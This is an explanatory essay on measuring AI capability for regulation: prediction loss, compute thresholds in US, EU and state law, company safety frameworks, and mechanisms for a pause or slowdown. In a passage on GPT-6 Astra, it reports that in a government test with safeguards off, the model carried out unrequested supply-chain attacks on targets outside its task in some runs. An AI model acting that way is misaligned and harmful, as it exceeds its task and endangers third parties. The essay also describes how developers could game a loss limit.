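Tokenizers may also distort comparisons between OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The tokenizer change could therefore hide some progress after GPT-4, but it could not explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

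### The choice of text

A model's loss per byte varies from one kind of text to another, so the ranking of two models can depend on the text used to test them. Suppose Model A has a loss per byte of 0.20 on code and 0.60 on prose, while Model B has 0.21 and 0.55. On a test that is half code and half prose, Model B has the lower loss, 0.380 against 0.400. If the test is nine-tenths code, Model A has the lower loss, 0.240 against 0.244. Someone therefore has to choose the mix of text before loss can rank the models, just as someone has to choose the weights in an index.

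OpenAI's codebase would be a poor common test. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of the codebase, they will have an advantage over other companies' models because they will have learned its naming conventions and internal tools. Rivals can't run the test unless OpenAI gives them the code, and they could then train on it. Microsoft's AI chief has said that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS.

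A neutral organisation could keep a secret collection of new text and run every developer's model on it. It would have to give each model the same amount of preceding text, because a model that has read the rest of a program predicts the next line much better. It would also need access to each base model, the version before post-training, because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. Companies usually offer the public only the post-trained version, so an outsider couldn't check the figure without their cooperation.

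Mowshowitz says that developers should publish their figures even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because the most useful information is how each company's loss changes over time. A common limit, however, needs comparable figures. Without them, a rule could only bar each developer from improving on its own best model, and a company that was behind would have to stay behind.

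### Three years with little change in loss

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model. GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2, already scores about 24 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

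This is the strongest evidence against using loss alone. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go noticeably below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.2, whose users can do things that GPT-4's users could not. A rule about dangerous abilities should apply when people can use those abilities, even if, as Pachocki could argue, GPT-4 already had the ability to reason and reinforcement learning only drew it out.

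The answer also makes his central claim hard to test. An ability that appears when loss falls counts as evidence that abilities come from prediction, while one that appears when loss stays the same counts as elicitation of something already there. A fairer test would apply the same modern post-training to the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-6.2. Any remaining difference in ability would come from the base models, though the test still wouldn't show that loss was the right measure of it.

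### Do abilities appear at particular losses?

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that loss predicts ability. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on the same data with the same tokenizer. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks at different points in training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

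On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did little better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb. This loss isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures, which were calculated on a different text with a different tokenizer.

An ability is called emergent if smaller or weaker models lack it and stronger ones suddenly show it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p¹⁰.

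| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model's prediction of each token improves steadily, but its test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, instead of whether it matched exactly, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

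Du and colleagues checked whether scoring explained their own thresholds by replacing the usual scores with continuous ones, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The thresholds remained, so scoring may not explain every sudden jump, though it seems to explain many.

A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still matter to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous. One wrong step invalidates a proof, and one wrong instruction can stop attack code from running. Gradual improvement in prediction can therefore suddenly change what people can do with a model. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does undermine the idea that a particular loss marks a special point. The loss at which a model becomes useful for a task depends on how long the task is and how much error it allows, so different abilities would appear at different losses.

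Neither study supports a forecast for losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Du and colleagues used one training recipe and models far weaker than today's, while OpenAI changed its data, methods and post-training as its loss fell. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know what will come next. His window extrapolates from recent progress. It is a reason to test carefully before a model reaches that window, but not evidence that a model at 0.71 is safe.

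### A better average can hide different changes

There is also evidence that loss can be used to compare models from different developers. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about 30 public models' average benchmark scores with the number of bits they needed to encode each character of text. This unit, like loss per byte, avoids most of the tokenizer problem. The relationship was close to a straight line, overall and in each of three areas. But the models varied widely in ability, so the good fit is little evidence that loss can rank two models of similar ability.

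The same fall in average loss can come from different improvements. Suppose that whether a program works depends on only 2% of its tokens. If a model's probability for each of those tokens rises from 10% to 50%, its average loss falls by 0.032. The loss falls by the same amount if the model gets no better at predicting those tokens but gives every other correct token a probability about 3% higher than before. The first change could make many more programs work, while the second might make hardly any difference.

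Loss also depends on how confident a model is, which matters when it makes mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 60% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60%. The other is right 70% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 95%. Their losses are

First model: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.67

Second model: −0.7 × ln 0.95 − 0.3 × ln 0.05 = 0.93

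The second model is more accurate but has the higher loss because its mistakes are so confident. It would have to be right about 79% of the time to match the first model's loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) concludes that perplexity selects a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the confidence. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers similarly say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. The second model is better for a user who sees only the answers, but it may be worse for one who relies on its stated probabilities.

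### The unknown floor

No model could reach a loss of zero on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A program, for example, may contain a random password or an arbitrary variable name. Pachocki says nobody knows how much of OpenAI's test text is unpredictable.

How much an improvement in loss matters depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. If the floor is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the loss that any model could still remove. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 15%. The formula that DeepMind fitted to its own models includes an estimate of the floor, but that estimate applies to a different text and tokenizer.

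Pachocki expects progress on loss to seem slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. This could happen on a long task. Suppose the task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors in different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time, although its loss per step has fallen by only about 0.009. If developers set a series of evenly spaced limits on loss, the later ones could therefore allow much larger gains in ability than the earlier ones.

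### Keeping the measured loss high

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit on how low loss can go would give them a reason to report a high one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would do almost everything just as well, but it would predict any text containing that letter extremely badly.

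Suppose 1% of the test's tokens contain a "Z", and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8. If the loss on all the other tokens is 0.69, the average is

0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.82

The model would then have a higher measured loss than GPT-6.2, even though its predictions of the other 99% of tokens were good enough to reach the window where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. An auditor would spot this trick at once from the token-by-token losses, but not from the average alone. A developer could also choose a less obvious target than a letter, such as one file format or programming language.

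In the comments on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection and adds that a limit on pretraining leaves developers free to do any amount of post-training. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, but he thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its model's performance on the test text.

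Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They also think a perplexity limit could be part of a larger set of rules.

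## How do existing laws and company policies decide which models count?

Governments have mostly used training compute, sometimes alongside parameter count or a company's revenue. The leading AI companies also began with compute, but now rely mainly on tests for particular dangerous abilities. None of the rules in this section uses prediction loss.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), used parameter count in one provision and compute in another. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts and has "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping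 non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

A developer can't apply the part about dangerous tasks without testing the model, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on training compute. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose better technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

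Next to the compute threshold, the parameter minimum made almost no difference. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after

10²⁶ / (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 830 trillion tokens.

That is about 55 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3. A model trained on as much text as Llama 3 would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold.

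A company that crossed the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, explain how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. It did not need permission to train or release anything. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

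President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates from April 2025 that only two publicly available models had exceeded the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Two thresholds in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

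The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A recital, an explanatory passage that helps people interpret the law, adds that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned this into a compute threshold. A model probably counts if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or images or video from text.

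The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers now typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The model size that corresponds to this threshold depends heavily on the amount of training data. A billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. With the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended in 2022, the same model would take only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 800 times less. At that ratio, a model would need 29 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

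In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it can generate text. A model below 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

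The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because ranking models is difficult, the Act presumes, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. This threshold does not rise as the most advanced models improve, so a mediocre model trained today with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still presumed to match them.

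### How a provider or the Commission can depart from the number

The presumption does not settle a model's status, because the provider can contest the classification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

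As of late November 2026, no provider seems to have announced a successful rebuttal. One could have succeeded without becoming public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which are:

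- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it;
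- its number of registered end users.

The Annex doesn't say how much each criterion should count. The Commission could designate a small model that scores very well, or a mediocre one that millions of people use, but it would have to justify each decision. This discretion lets it designate capable models below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Parameter count is still one of the criteria, though it seems to add little once the Commission knows a model's compute and test results.

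After a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

### An "initial" threshold that has not moved

Lawmakers expected the 10²⁵ figure to change. In Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, they called it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can make these changes through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative process, although Parliament and the member states can object.

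The European Commission has been considering a change to the compute threshold for over a year. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

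The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But the version of Article 51 on the Commission's website in late November still set the threshold at 10²⁵. The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

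The two reasons for adjusting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware lets more developers afford that much compute, which is a reason to raise it if the Commission wants to supervise only a few leading models.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold?

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have used more than the current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The table gives their medians, with the intervals in brackets.

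| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Their method starts with the total compute that developers use for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference and experiments.

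Next, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and about 9% to models between ten and a hundred times smaller. Each year's largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. The program draws models at random from each size band until that band's compute runs out, and repeats the whole calculation a thousand times with different assumptions.

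Kumar and Manning set the method up using data from 2017 to 2023, so checking it against 2020 to 2023 gave it only limited support, although the true numbers all fell within their intervals. The forecast for the end of 2024 was a better test, at least for the number of models. The forecast was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24.

The forecast is also not a count of the models the EU will regulate, because some models will never be available in Europe and companies that modify existing models may have duties of their own. The medians are probably too low because the data include only models that are notable in some way, such as being widely cited or expensive.

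Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model. A rule that applied to every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

For example, suppose developers use 100 units of compute to train all of one year's models, including 15 units for the largest. Models that use between 1.5 and 15 units account for 90 of those units. If they average 6 units each, there are 15 of them. The next year, total compute and the compute used for each model both quadruple. The largest model takes 60 units, and models that use between 6 and 60 units account for 360 units. They average 24 units each, so there are again 15. A threshold at one tenth of the largest model's training compute covers 15 models in both years.

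A threshold fixed at 1.5 units covers 15 models in the first year. In the second year it covers the 15 largest new models and those between 1.5 and 6 units, which would number about nine if sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The yearly number then rises by about nine each year. The forecast follows this pattern quite closely, since its medians imply about 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years.

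A moving threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, but it can exempt a model because another developer has trained a larger one. If the largest model so far took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a new model with 10²⁶ would be covered. If a rival had first trained one with 3 × 10²⁷, the same model would not be covered, though it would be just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for, say, three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. Developers would then know the threshold before starting a short training run, though not a long one.

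### California and New York add revenue

Two American states consider both training compute and company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the 2023 order, it specifies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

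All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the large ones must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law uses revenue to identify the companies that can afford these heavier duties, not to measure danger.

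The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its second condition was a $100 million threshold for the developer's spending on compute. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models, which a compute threshold alone would miss. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's and replaced the spending condition with revenue of over $500 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

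These rules all use compute, so their differences are easy to see. The table applies each threshold to three models, ignoring every other condition.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, general-purpose (10²³) | EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Order 14110 and California (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
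| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp have the same answer in every column, despite five years of progress between them. The revenue condition in the California law doesn't fix this, because it applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue and a very capable model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under that law.

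### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed dropping the model threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025. The rules would instead apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research and development above a large sum, for example $1 billion. They would cover how those companies develop and use AI in general.

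Some argue that much of the risk does not come from any single finished model. A company may use an unreleased model to do its own research, fail to protect its methods from spies, or combine several models into one system. A rule based on a model's training compute may miss all of these risks. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as institutions, in addition to supervising their products.

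GPT-5 supports the case for rules based on a company's spending. A compute threshold could easily have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger GPT-5, but a rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both without anyone having to compare them. Outsiders can also check spending more easily than training compute, since companies keep accounts and auditors already inspect them.

The main objection to a spending threshold is that, like a compute threshold, it will miss a small company that cheaply matches last year's frontier models. A government could keep a separate rule for unusually capable models from small companies, but it would need a way to identify those models.

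Companies could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting up or by booking research under another name. California's law addresses the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. Accounting rules are better developed than rules for counting FLOP, so I think evasion is a smaller problem for spending thresholds than for compute thresholds.

A more basic limit is that an entity-based rule only determines which companies are regulated. A covered company may have dozens of models, most of them harmless, and someone still has to decide which need expensive tests and which need strong safeguards. Company policies have had to address this problem.

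### When companies decide to test

Under early safety policies, companies decided when to test a new model by comparing it with their own previous models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for testing at every doubling of effective compute.

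Effective compute includes gains from better methods, so a developer can reach the trigger without a bigger computer. The policy compares a new model only with the company's own earlier models, so it avoids the hardest part of ranking, which is comparing models from different companies.

These triggers became less useful with reasoning models, which gained a lot from a training stage that used little compute. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but added a second trigger of six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. OpenAI's 2025 version replaced the doubling with a description that covers new frontier models and any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that is a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". This is more flexible than a multiple, but it leaves OpenAI to judge what is substantial.

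The triggers only determined when to run tests. Capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger protection, by describing abilities that require it. One threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed better security against theft and better defences against misuse.

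These descriptions leave a lot to judgement. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not confirmed this. A year later, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, but someone outside the company could read the same results and disagree.

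### The designation of GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two main levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is High if, roughly, it removes the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

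On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra OpenAI's first model at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later but kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios.

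To make this decision, OpenAI only had to compare Astra with one description. It did not have to decide whether Astra is more powerful than Claude Fable 5.1, or how much mathematics should count relative to coding. The tests on which Astra trails Fable 5.1 have no bearing on whether Astra can break into well-defended systems.

Some outside evidence suggests that Astra's abilities in this area are unusual. TNW reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs. The result suggests that Astra is more dangerous than Sol, though simulated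 targets may be easier than real ones, and it doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's exact definition.

This arrangement is weak because OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and made the decision. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of extra safeguards could interpret the same definition more narrowly. The approach also covers only listed dangers, so a model with an unforeseen dangerous ability would not cross any threshold.

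The United States government now uses a similar approach, but makes the decision itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must score on these tests to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no figure for parameters, compute or revenue.

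Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass or fail them, but it also prevents the public and rival companies from checking why one model is covered and another is not.

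## What could a pause or slowdown measure?

A poor measure does less harm in a reporting duty than in a pause. If California's law covers a harmless model, the developer publishes some unnecessary documents, and if the EU's threshold misses a capable model, the Commission can designate it later. A pause prohibits something, usually the training of new models, so its mistakes are harder to undo. A pause that covers a harmless model stops useful work, and one that misses a dangerous model leaves the developer with parameters that others can copy or steal. The rule also has to apply before training, when there is no model to test.

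Companies that hold back also need to know whether their rivals are doing the same. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

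Public test results can't show whether a company has kept to a short pause. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so a company that loses six weeks should score about 1.6 points lower than it otherwise would have. The index's 90% intervals are about six points wide, enough to hide that difference. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Three months of progress is about 3.5 points, so a company that paused could lose its whole lead to a cheating rival before the index clearly showed the change.

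### Caps on training compute

A compute cap prohibits training runs that use more than a stated number of operations. It can apply before training starts, and inspectors can check it. But models can still improve under a fixed cap, because better methods get more out of the same compute. For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the table shows how much compute the methods in use when the cap began would need to match later runs at the cap.

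| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 took about 100 times as much compute as the previous one. On that scale, two years under the cap would allow about half a generation of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, more than three-quarters if it improves sixfold, and a whole generation if it improves tenfold, the rate Anson Ho now considers most likely.

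The cap would still slow things down. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain in efficiency, effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. On a logarithmic scale, developers would keep

ln 3 / ln 15 = 41%

of their previous rate of growth, or 53% if efficiency improves sixfold. This assumes that a cap has no effect on efficiency research, which is doubtful. Some new methods show their full advantage only in very large runs, and the cap would rule those out. On the other hand, developers who could no longer buy progress with more chips would put more effort into methods.

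A developer that obeyed the cap could still improve its data, training methods and harnesses, and let its models reason for longer. If the cap applied to each run, the developer could also train a model to the limit and then do further reinforcement learning runs on it, each below the limit. A cap therefore has to count all the training that goes into a model, which brings back the disputes about teacher models, merged models and synthetic data.

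A treaty could respond by lowering the cap every year. To hold ability constant, the cap would have to fall each year by the same factor as efficiency rises, and estimates of that factor range from about 3 to about 60. Suppose the treaty's administrators assume a factor of 3 and it is actually 6. After two years they will have cut the cap by a factor of 9 when they needed to cut it by 36, so a training run at the cap will achieve as much as a run with four times the original cap would have at the start. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap will be a quarter of the level needed to hold ability constant.

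The other response is to restrict the research that erodes the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would place training runs above a "monitored threshold" under the supervision of an international authority and limit them to techniques on an approved list. Its broad definition of training methods includes network designs, optimisers, tokenizers, reinforcement-learning algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data.

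The draft also prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, including on models that existed before the agreement. That is about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A company that now uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have to cut that amount by a factor of 200. The limit would close much of the gap that reasoning models opened in compute thresholds, though developers could still improve harnesses and use more compute at inference.

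If the list worked, the cap would erode much more slowly. But inspectors would have to read training code as well as count operations, and decide when a change amounts to a new technique, which can be hard to judge. For example, DeepMind's researchers attributed part of the error in the 2020 scaling laws to a learning-rate schedule, which is only a few lines of code.

### Replacing the chips

The "hardwired pause" proposed in an October 2026 paper would replace the chips that can train models with chips that can only run them. This would avoid most of these judgements. Nobody would have to decide which models are more powerful, because nobody would have the chips to train any large model.

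A chip could be good at running a model but very bad at training one, because training, unlike inference, has to work backwards through the network to adjust the parameters.

The difficult part of designing an inference-only chip is making it bad enough at training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of manufacturing such chips as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. It says developers could probably repurpose some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Others may already be unsuitable for training, for instance because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Designers would also have to anticipate determined attempts to get round the limits they built in.

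This design replaces the measurement of models with an inventory of chips. The inventory would have to be quite complete. An Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, so the number of them that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at full speed is

10²⁵ / (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1,000.

At 40% of full speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it would take about 2,500 chips. Newer chips are faster, so a hidden stock could be even smaller. The inventory also needs a definition of an AI chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty describes AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations, but says an annex would have to define them more precisely.

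Developers could keep getting more out of finished models by writing better harnesses, running more attempts at each problem, combining several models and giving them more tools. The gains that Fowler and colleagues found from combining existing models suggest room for progress without any training, though it would presumably run out sooner than progress from training. The hardwired pause is also very blunt, since it would stop even a hospital from training a large model on medical scans.

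### Limits on automated research

Much of the recent concern is about AI systems that speed up AI research, which might make progress too fast for anyone to check. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking their government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, but they want the government to prepare.

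Under their plan, the government would specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a threshold is passed, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that an intervention should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should not put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

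The hard part is choosing what the threshold should measure. One candidate is the share of research work that AI does, and another is how much faster the research goes. They can give very different answers. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI does all of it ten times as fast as people did. The project now takes

70% + 3% = 73%

of the original time. AI does all the coding, yet the project goes only 1.37 times as fast. A threshold based on the share of code that AI writes would apply long before one based on a doubling of speed.

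METR has tried to measure how fast models are improving. WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, and that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI. That attribution depends on a guess about how fast Anthropic would have gone without AI, and METR could make the estimate only because Anthropic gave it access. If such an estimate could trigger a legal limit, a company would have good reason to show evaluators less.

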